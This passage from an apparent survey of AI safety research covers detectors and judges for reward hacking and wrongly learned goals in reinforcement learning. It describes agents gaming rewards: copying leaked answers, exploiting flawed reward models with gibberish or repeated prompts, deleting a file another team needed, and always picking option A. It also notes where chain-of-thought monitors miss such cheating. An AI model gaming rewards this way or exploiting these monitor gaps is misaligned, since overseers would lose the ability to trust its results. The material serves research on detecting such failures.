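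These base rates come from test scenarios, and ordinary use may be very different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Most everyday requests offer no such opportunity. Base rates can also vary widely between scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average rate of 0.8%, but 80% of the alarms would be correct in that one scenario and none in the others. A team should therefore estimate the base rate separately for each type of task, as far as its data allow.

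A team can watch how often alarms occur instead of acting on each one. With s = 80% and f = 5%, an honest policy sets off the alarm in 5% of runs and one that cheats as often as Grok 4.7 does so in 43%, a difference that a few dozen runs would reveal. A policy that cheats in 0.8% of runs sets it off in 5.6%. About 5,300 runs are enough to distinguish this from 5% with reasonable confidence, but only if the team knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. A threshold based on 1,999 trusted prompts leaves that rate uncertain by about half a percentage point, nearly as much as the 0.6-point difference the team is trying to detect. Reducing the uncertainty to a tenth of a point would take more than 47,000 trusted prompts.

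## Evidence from reward hacking during training

Researchers have tested parts of this kind of alarm during training, but apparently nobody has tested the whole of it. A full test would compare a policy's implied preferences with a separate judge's scores during reinforcement learning, then report how much reward hacking the comparison caught and how many false alarms it raised. The closest work is by Liu and colleagues, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, which is also the source of the trafficking and recruitment cases. They measured disagreement before reinforcement learning began and used it to choose which responses needed human labels.

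### Conflict as a guide to labeling

Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as merging two sources of knowledge, the policy's existing behavior and the reward model's scores. Training only strengthens what the policy already does when the two agree, but overrides the policy when they conflict. Overriding the policy helps if the reward model has learned something the policy hasn't, which they call complementary knowledge. It does harm if the reward model is wrong, which they call shared ignorance because neither model has learned about the subject. Their four published examples cover both outcomes.

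| Subject and response | Policy's probability | Reward model's score | Effect of training | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, safe answer | Low | High | Safe answer becomes more likely | Complementary knowledge |
| Toxic waste, harmful answer | Low | High | Harmful answer becomes more likely | Shared ignorance |
| Trafficking, harmful answer | High | Low | Harmful answer becomes less likely | Complementary knowledge |
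| Recruitment, safe answer | High | Low | Safe answer becomes less likely | Shared ignorance |

The scores alone can't separate the two kinds of conflict, which is why Liu and colleagues want a person to check every strong one.

Shared ignorance in this sense differs from shared error. In the toxic-waste case, the policy happened to give the harmful advice a low probability, so the disagreement was visible. If it had given that advice a high probability, the two models would have agreed and nobody would have checked the case.

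The judge here is the reward model that will later train the policy, which makes it a poor choice once training is under way. Before training starts, the two models have learned from mostly different data and can still disagree usefully. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample several responses to each training prompt from the policy.
2. Keep the prompts that pass the τ and PACS thresholds described earlier.
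3. If this leaves more cases than the labeling budget allows, keep those with the highest average PACS.
4. Collect labels for these cases and fine-tune the reward model on them.
5. Train the policy with the corrected reward model, and repeat the procedure if any of the budget is left.

The main experiments used a single round and an unlimited budget. The safety data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 82,000 comparisons covering 19 categories of harm. The policy and the reward model were the two Pythia models described earlier, the smaller of which has 1 billion parameters. For helpfulness, each model trained on a different 30% of a public set of Anthropic comparisons, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

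Stronger models replaced human labelers. Labels came from either GPT-4o or a "gold" reward model for each task, which also scored the finished policies. The table shows results with the gold models' labels. At each PACS threshold, random selection used the same number of cases as conflict-based selection.

| Method | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no new labels | 3.92 | −2.32 |
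| Random selection, lowest threshold | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Conflict-based selection, lowest threshold | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| Random selection, highest threshold | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Conflict-based selection, highest threshold | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Conflict-based selection beat random selection at all three thresholds on both tasks. The advantage at the highest threshold was 2.26 points on safety and 2.33 on helpfulness. The same model supplied the labels and measured the result, which could have inflated these numbers, but labels from GPT-4o led to similar scores (−3.53 on safety and 3.31 on helpfulness).

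Liu and colleagues also argue that higher thresholds work better because they select more extreme conflicts, so fewer labels produce a larger improvement. But the random baseline also received fewer labels at the higher threshold, and its safety score still improved by 2.91 points, compared with 4.49 for conflict-based selection. Something other than conflict must therefore explain much of the improvement, perhaps ordinary variation between training runs.

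The experiments support the narrower conclusion that labels on high-conflict cases corrected this reward model better than labels on random cases did. This improvement doesn't show how many of the flagged cases were real errors, because the labels could have been useful whether the reward model was wrong on 20% or 80% of those cases. Liu and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

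#### Conflict after training

Liu and colleagues also measured the conflict between each trained policy and the gold reward model, which is closer to what an alarm would do. The safest of the three policies trained with conflict-based selection had the most conflict with the gold model, which is the opposite of what an alarm would need. As the selection threshold rose, the average PACS increased from 0.0003 to 0.036 and then 0.16, while the safety score (lower is safer) went from 1.59 to 1.60 and then −2.90. Liu and colleagues suggest that once a policy is mostly safe, only subtle, low-stakes disagreements remain.

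The paper's text describes the rank measure, τ, as falling slightly over the same three policies, but its results table shows τ rising from 0.0019 to 0.32 and then 0.34, which would mean closer agreement. The PACS and τ figures therefore indicate opposite trends in agreement.

An average PACS of 0.0003 is also strange, because it would mean that the standardized scores matched almost perfectly, and τ should then be close to 1 rather than 0. One possible explanation is that this policy gave nearly the same response every time it answered a prompt. Tied scores would push both measures towards zero, and the rise in PACS might then reflect more varied responses rather than more conflict.

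The helpfulness figures have a different problem. Plain training has an average PACS of 1.85, which requires largely opposite rankings, but its average τ is 0.27. These numbers are hard to reconcile under the published definitions, so neither task gives good evidence about whether conflict tracks the quality of a trained policy.

### Agreement over the course of training

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tracked the agreement during training between two scorers, the proxy that the policy was learning to satisfy and a stronger model standing in for a human expert. Neither scorer was the policy's own implied reward, so their evidence is relevant to this warning signal only to the extent that a policy adopts its proxy's preferences.

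The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. In each case, the proxy was based on the same model as the policy. The experts were Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The researchers measured agreement by correlating the proxy's advantages with the expert's, where a response's *advantage* is its score minus the average score for that prompt.

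There is a simple argument for why this correlation should predict whether training helps. Suppose each training step raises a response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy. The change in the expert's average score is then proportional to

average of (expert's score × proxy's advantage)

which is positive on any prompt where the two scorers are positively correlated.

In the experiments, agreement fell as training went on, and it tended to fall faster when the proxy was easier to exploit. This was clearest with a proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores. Agreement rose sharply each time Ye and Benton retrained this proxy on fresh scores, but within about 200 steps the policy was exploiting it again, and both agreement and the expert's score declined. A proxy that was also trained on the expert's written reasoning was much more robust.

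But in one run, Ye and Benton repeatedly gave the proxy a new grading rubric, and in the later rounds the correlation was sometimes still positive while the expert's score went down.

Averaging the correlation across prompts could be part of the reason, because the average ignores how much the expert's scores vary on each prompt. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on one prompt, where the expert's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and −0.2 on another, where the standard deviation is 10 points. The average correlation is positive, at 0.3, but if training standardizes the proxy's scores within each prompt, as is common, the effect on the expert's score is proportional to 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2. The argument also ignores how changing one response's probability affects the others.

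Measuring the correlation cleanly took about 1,000 expert-scored responses. Ye and Benton used fewer to decide when to stop training. In their experiments with rubrics and example gradings, the expert scored about 100 responses every 50 steps, and they stopped if the expert's average score had clearly fallen. A team that has a judge it trusts may do better to track the judge's average score than the judge's agreement with anything else.

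Ye and Benton also tried choosing the most contested responses for expert feedback, much as Liu and colleagues did, and found no benefit over choosing at random. The two studies used the selected examples differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Ye and Benton chose 5 to 10 examples from a pool of about 100 and either put them in a grader's prompt or used them to write its rubric. Their results varied more between two prompts made from the same examples than between selection methods. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on everything they selected.

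#### The size of a gap and its growth

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the growth of a gap between two judges matters and that its size means little. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

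At first both scores rose. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. If the stronger judge were merely stricter, its score would stay a constant amount below the training judge's, and the two would rise and fall together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern.

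Their comparisons between runs also show why the size of the gap is a poor guide. They tested a remedy that leaves out a random part of the criteria at each step. With a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and about 30% of the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score late in training was higher than without the remedy (18.0 versus 16.3), but the gap was also slightly larger (50.7 versus 50.0).

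*SeekJudge* (2026) has a cleaner second measure of success because its policies operate a computer, and a rule-based check can determine whether they completed the task. The reward model and the check both evaluated every attempt during training. The table shows how many percentage points each pass rate rose over 75 steps, averaged over three applications.

| Reward model used in training | Rise according to the reward model | Rise according to the check | Unconfirmed rise |
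|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The check did not confirm five-sixths of the apparent progress with CUAJudge. OS-Themis's pass rate was well below the check's throughout, by 16.9 points at the start and 13.9 at the end. An alarm based on the size of the gap would have gone off for OS-Themis from the beginning, even though its unconfirmed rise was the smallest of the three.

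An alarm that triggers only when agreement falls can miss reward hacking if agreement was low from the start. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the correlation between the training reward and the true reward stayed near zero while the training reward climbed. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions dropped by 43 percentage points. Checking the correlation before training would have revealed the problem. Tracking distance from the starting policy would have helped little, because the KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, when accuracy on a smaller test set had already fallen from 50% at step 15 to 33%.

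None of these experiments had a known starting point for the hacking, so they can't show exactly how early an alarm would have gone off. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge, which lets researchers pinpoint the step at which the policy begins to exploit them. This setup would be a natural place to test disagreement alarms.

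### Responses that split two reward models

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues searched for responses on which two reward models disagree, then checked how many were bad. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that one reward model (the target) scores above average and the other scores very low. It keeps only responses on which the two models' disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the typical level for ordinary responses.

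They attacked three public reward models that were among the best at the time. The table shows how often each kind of judge rated the attacking response worse than the other response in the pair, although the target reward model had scored the attacking response higher. Four people judged 50 pairs for each target, and the two language models judged 128.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
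|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model, also a Nemotron, gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks that worked on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, which is encouraging for using one reward model to check another.

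The 24% in the table is less encouraging. Llama 405B and the reward model it failed to correct both belong to Meta's Llama 3 family, so the failure may come from errors the two models share, though one comparison can't establish that.

Despite these success rates, disagreement seems to be close to useless for ranking ordinary responses by quality. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between disagreement and quality in a version of the experiment where a gold reward model defined quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the attacking responses, where disagreement was much higher. Disagreement seems to be informative when it is very high, which is a reason to set a high threshold for treating it as a warning.

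Another experiment shows that disagreement alone didn't explain the search's success. The search gave the second reward model's low score about ten times as much weight as the target's high score. Weighting them equally, which amounts to searching for the largest difference between the two scores, reduced the success rate from 93% to 16%. Two reward models' scores for a response can differ widely even when both are high. When reviewing the policy's own responses, a low score from the judge may therefore matter more than a large gap.

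Ordinary reward hacking also produces far fewer of these extreme cases. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. It won under the target reward model but lost under the gold one on only about 8% of prompts, and many of its responses were still good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. An alarm tested only on deliberate attacks would therefore look better than it is. Bukharin and colleagues also note that the search can't find flaws that both reward models share, such as the bias toward lists that Eisenstein's team found.

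### Detectors that need no second ranking

Some detectors examine how the policy reached its answer instead of having another model judge the answer. TRACE, introduced in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), is based on the idea that cheating is usually easier than doing the task. It cuts off a model's written reasoning at various points, forces the model to answer at once, and records how often the answer earns the training reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the reasoning used.

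A cheating model might earn the reward 90% of the time wherever its reasoning is cut, so the area would be 0.9. An honest model might earn nothing until three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, then improve steadily to 100%, which gives an area of about 0.13. The threshold is the policy's average score before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that it hadn't yet learned to cheat.

The experiments used two kinds of loophole in mathematics and coding. In one, the prompt leaked the answer, for instance disguised as a problem number. In the other, a faulty reward accepted any negative number as correct in mathematics and any program containing the word "else" in coding. The baseline was a chain-of-thought monitor, a language model that checks the policy's reasoning for signs of cheating.

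Wang, Joshi and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. In one test, a single small policy saw the same kind of problems with and without leaked answers. In mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1, because the policy wrote plausible explanations for solutions it had copied.

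The other method compares gradients, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each response more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compute each response's gradient for small sets of parameters added to the five layers that transform the text most, and compress it into a short vector. They then sort the vectors into two clusters. A strong language model serves as an outside judge, but it inspects only 32 responses, the 16 nearest the center of each cluster, to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

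| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Coding with leaked answers | about 0.8 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |

On math problems with leaked answers, the fingerprints detected cheating from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the monitor 0.43. The fingerprints performed worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. This tendency may also cause problems when hacks are very rare, as they often are after deployment.

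F1 scores depend on how common hacks are, which makes them hard to translate into a false-alarm rate. If half the responses are hacks, flagging every response scores 0.67, so a score of 0.6 can be modest.

Wang, Pham and colleagues found other evidence that the fingerprints work. They stopped training before cheating took over, used the fingerprints to filter out suspicious responses, and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. In mathematics, genuine accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% when they filtered with TRACE and 32.0% when they selected responses at random. Without intervention, genuine accuracy would have ended at 5.7%.

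TRACE works only when the policy writes out its reasoning and cheating is easier than doing the task. Overthinking easy problems can also raise a policy's TRACE score. TRACE would probably miss padding, because a padded answer takes the policy no less effort than a concise one.

Neither paper tests disagreement with a judge as an alternative, but the two loopholes suggest how it would perform. When the prompt leaks the answer, the policy's final answer is correct, so a judge that looks only at answers would approve it and no disagreement would appear. When the reward accepts any negative number, the policy's answer is wrong, and a simple check against the right answer would catch it. The chain-of-thought monitor did especially badly on that loophole in some models, because the policy reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. The two approaches therefore seem complementary.

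### Studies that bring the pieces together

A judge can detect much reward hacking even without the policy's preferences. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six language models whether each of about 5,000 responses was a reward hack. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random hack higher than a random clean response. The best models had an AUROC of 0.96, and two of them falsely flagged only 2.2% and 3.5% of clean responses. The weakest, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.82 and falsely flagged 35%. Of the models tested on all the data, the four strongest were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the two datasets where the policy used tools over many turns than on the other data.

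Detectors built for a single setting can do even better. *hacktrace* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.998 for detecting hacking in code generation when comparing responses to the same problem. To be useful alongside such detectors, an alarm based on disagreement would have to provide information they don't.

The implied reward also contains information about hacking. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it without access to token probabilities. They trained a network to identify the one response in a set that came from the trained policy rather than from the model before training. A network that does this perfectly has learned the log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. The reconstructed reward correlated with the reward used in training at 0.89 or higher. They then split it into features and looked for ones that were unusually active in known examples of hacking.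 These features detected hacked responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for thresholds on proxy measures. The method uses known examples in place of an external judge, so it is less suited to kinds of hacking that nobody has seen yet.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the closest side-by-side comparison in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong language model to check answers against a list of criteria. Three frontier models from different companies formed an outside panel. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied but the whole panel rejected.

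With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a signal from the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write responses with the list of criteria in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same responses without the list. The difference in log-probability per token shrinks as the policy learns to respond without the list as it would with it. Within each training run, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate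 when to stop.

So a signal from the policy's probabilities did about as well as an expensive panel at finding when to stop training. The signal compares the policy with itself under two prompts rather than with a reference model, so it isn't the implied reward. No one tested whether combining it with the panel's verdicts works better than using either alone.

Both signals also depended on the same criteria. When the panel's models used the criteria to compare answers from the strong-judge medical run with the original model's answers, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, and about 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including things. The signal from the policy's probabilities kept improving until the end of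 that run. Using a judge from another company didn't reveal the decline when that judge had the same criteria, but judging without the criteria did.

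## Detecting a wrongly learned goal

A policy that has learned the wrong goal is harder to detect than an incompetent one. An incompetent game-playing agent gets stuck or dies early, whereas an agent with the wrong goal plays skilfully and confidently but ends up in the wrong place.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) introduces a statistical test to distinguish a failure of skill from a wrongly learned goal. The test estimates the probability that an agent's path across a grid was aimed at some goal rather than produced by fixed reactions to its surroundings. On paths the researchers constructed, it gave 0.07 for an agent whose skills had failed. It gave 0.9999 both for an agent that headed efficiently to the wrong square and for one that always found the right square. Evidence that an agent is competent therefore doesn't show whether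 its goal is right.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving right had always led to the coin in training, and moving right was apparently the easier goal to learn.

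The agent's success rate can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of new levels. But a simple script that kept moving and jumping to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path.

A little variety in training largely prevents the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by moving the coin in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then learned to find coins anywhere. Both remedies require developers to know which two goals training has failed to separate.

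### Three judges for the same policy

Suppose the coin lies in the middle of a level. In one run, the agent takes the coin. In another, it jumps over the coin and reaches the wall. A policy that has learned to move right prefers the second run. The table shows how idealized judges would score the two runs.

| Judge | Takes the coin | Reaches the wall | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same levels, learned "move right" | 0 | 1 | None |
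| Trained on levels with moved coins | 1 | 0 | Disagrees with the policy |
| Ensemble of five, all learned "move right" | 0 | 1 | None |
| Ensemble of five, one learned "get the coin" | 0.2 | 0.8 | Members disagree |

A judge trained on the same levels could learn either goal, because its data fit both. Langosco's agent had something close to such a judge in its *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic helped train the policy and shared many of its layers. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference.

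The critic and the policy did disagree about the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it. The policy had apparently learned "move right" and the critic "get to the wall". An alarm based on this disagreement would have gone off long after the agent passed the coin, and neither the policy nor the critic favored the coin.

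A judge trained on levels with moved coins agrees with the policy while the coin is still ahead, because both goals favor moving right. They disagree when the agent could take the coin but jumps over it, which is when a warning is useful. But a team with those levels could also train the policy on them, so a separate judge is most useful when retraining is expensive or when the levels became available only after training.

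An ensemble gives a warning only if its members learned different goals. If each of K members independently has a probability q of learning "get the coin", the probability that the ensemble contains both goals is

1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K

With q = 5%, this probability is 23% for five members and 64% for twenty. With q = 1%, it is 5% for five and 18% for twenty. Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure across several random seeds, so q was probably small in their setup.

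Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a possible explanation. They treat a policy as a weighted mixture of simpler policies and prove that, when two of these tie for the highest training reward, reinforcement learning widens any lead one of them had at the start. In ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model, the same simpler policy probably has the initial lead, so training would tend to push them all towards the same goal.

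### What the judge needs to know

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every situation used for training. The paper proves that training in such an environment can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, if the goals diverge badly there and the training method doesn't favor any of the policies that are optimal in training over the others. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and how often it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

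The same reasoning applies to a judge fitted to ambiguous data. To detect the failure, a judge needs information that distinguishes the two goals, such as labeled examples in which the goals conflict, a written instruction that mentions the coin, or a rule that checks whether the agent has collected it.

The monitor also has to run on inputs where the goals conflict. On the original CoinRun levels, even a perfect judge would approve of everything the policy did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels that separate the goals "distinguishing levels" and checks that low scores on them come from a wrong goal, not from lost skill. In one game, the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. No distinguishing level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent that carried more than three keys was probably prioritizing keys too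 highly.

Sometimes no available judge has the necessary information. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels, all of which are right, to say whether code is correct. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward in training, but they differ on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the model has learned to imitate the engineer, the engineer will agree with its answers when judging them later, even for code with those bugs.

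### Asking for help when uncertain

If a good judge is impractical to consult at every step, the policy could consult it only when uncertain. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and an expert agent on levels with moved coins. The ordinary agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins, and at each step it could let the expert choose the action.

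The researchers tested five rules for requesting help based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Under one rule, the agent requested help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, set at a chosen percentile of the values from the training levels. The agent collected more coins with each of the five rules than without help, and the rules performed about equally well. But the agent rarely requested help near the coin. Most requests came at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

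A threshold set to trigger requests on 20% of steps in the training levels also triggered them on about 20% of steps in the new levels, and the match was similarly close at other percentiles. This suggests that the agent was about as confident overall with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training, so a monitor that tracked average uncertainty would probably have detected nothing unusual.

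Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what normal inputs look like and flags the rest. It barely improved on the five rules when applied to the game images, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the images. But requesting help at random worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than the five rules. Random requests occur throughout the level, so some come early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

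To see how much better a request rule could be, the researchers trained two rules directly on levels with moved coins. Both rules far outperformed every other method, but they worked differently.

| What the rule could see | Requests with a coin present | Requests with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule that used the image triggered help requests when the coin appeared. The other rule tended to trigger them near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. That inference may be slightly too strong, because Langosco's agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't detect it would have. Still, a judge that reads only the policy's internal state may lack the feature that separates the two goals. The same could be true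 of probes on a language model's activations.

A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three, and random requests again did surprisingly well. In 15 environments, rules trained on the test levels did better when they used the raw observations than when they used only the agent's internal state. These results are weaker evidence about wrong goals because the tests involved unfamiliar tasks in general. The CoinRun levels, for example, varied in difficulty.

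### Training models to disagree

Ordinary ensemble members may all learn the same goal, so some researchers train models to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognize either the animal or the background. The paper's method, DivDis, trains one network with two output layers, called heads. Both heads have to classify the labeled pictures correctly. On unlabeled pictures from a new setting, training minimizes the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.

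If the unlabeled pictures show both animals equally often on both backgrounds, a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background agree half the time, and their predictions have zero mutual information. Training the heads to give opposite answers wouldn't work, because two heads can always contradict each other while relying on the same feature. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the head that labels the most of them correctly is kept.

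Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs. In the training set, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, and an ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither member had learned to recognize the birds reliably.

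The method depends heavily on the unlabeled data. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains each new model to contradict the earlier ones. DivDis worked best when the two features were unrelated in the unlabeled data, and D-BAT worked best when they always conflicted. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the features always coincided, as they had in training, neither method did better than chance. Training more than two models did not meaningfully improve the results.

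For CoinRun, this means the unlabeled levels must already include moved coins. Armstrong and colleagues used 50 such levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. When trained on the average of both candidates, which required no human choice, it did so in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check, and two of the researchers work for the company behind it.

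In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) apply a related idea to reward models for language. They train many heads on the same preferences and give more weight to those that best match a few new labels. With labels for harmlessness, accuracy on harmlessness comparisons rose from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fully retraining the reward model on such data gave 73.3%. The training method doesn't explicitly keep the heads different, and reweighting cannot recover a goal that the heads don't cover.

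### Tests on language models

Few tests of this failure have used language models, and apparently none compares a policy's implied preferences with an external judge's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment as its example. Two studies from the summer of 2026 are the most relevant.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a version of CoinRun from multiple-choice mathematics questions. They trained models on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 questions with the options shuffled. For comparison, they also trained models on questions with shuffled options.

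| Model | Training | Accuracy | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Shuffled | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Shuffled | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

Some larger Qwen models kept solving the problems despite the same training. A policy that always chooses A would agree with a perfect judge on every training question but disagree on about three-quarters of the questions with shuffled answers. A judge trained on the same questions might also have learned to prefer A, but nobody tested this.

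In many responses, the model worked out the correct number and then chose A, even though A was wrong. In one, it calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and answered A. A judge could treat such contradictions as a warning without knowing anything about the position of the answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, a check that extracted the final number from the reasoning found contradictions in 19% of responses, while GPT-4.1-mini reported them in 66%. But GPT-4.1-mini also reported them in 31% of responses from a small Gemma model trained on shuffled questions, compared with 6% for the numeric check, so some of its reports were probably wrong.

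The preference for A also spread to other subjects. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it by honest work, the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Swapping the options is an easy way to tell the two goals apart. After 200 more training steps on shuffled mathematics questions, the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A, so a monitor should also cover subjects outside the training data.

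Barzdukas and colleagues built a model with two personas. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. A judge would easily spot the refusals, but only if someone ran it on questions labeled B. In another version, the personas gave wrong answers instead of refusing, and training on one label again worsened performance on the other. A judge could detect that failure only if it could answer the questions itself.

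## Detecting distribution shift after deployment

Researchers testing for a wrong goal can choose inputs that expose it, such as questions with shuffled answers. After deployment, users choose the inputs, and usually nobody supplies the correct answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes this problem in fraud detection, where a bank may learn only weeks later whether a payment was fraudulent. Chatbot developers never learn whether most responses were correct.

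Many changes in the inputs also do no harm. If customers find a new use for a policy and the policy handles the new requests well, an alarm would only waste reviewers' time. A useful monitor therefore has to recognize harmful changes from unlabeled inputs alone. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so not all of it applies to language models.

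### Training a model to disagree

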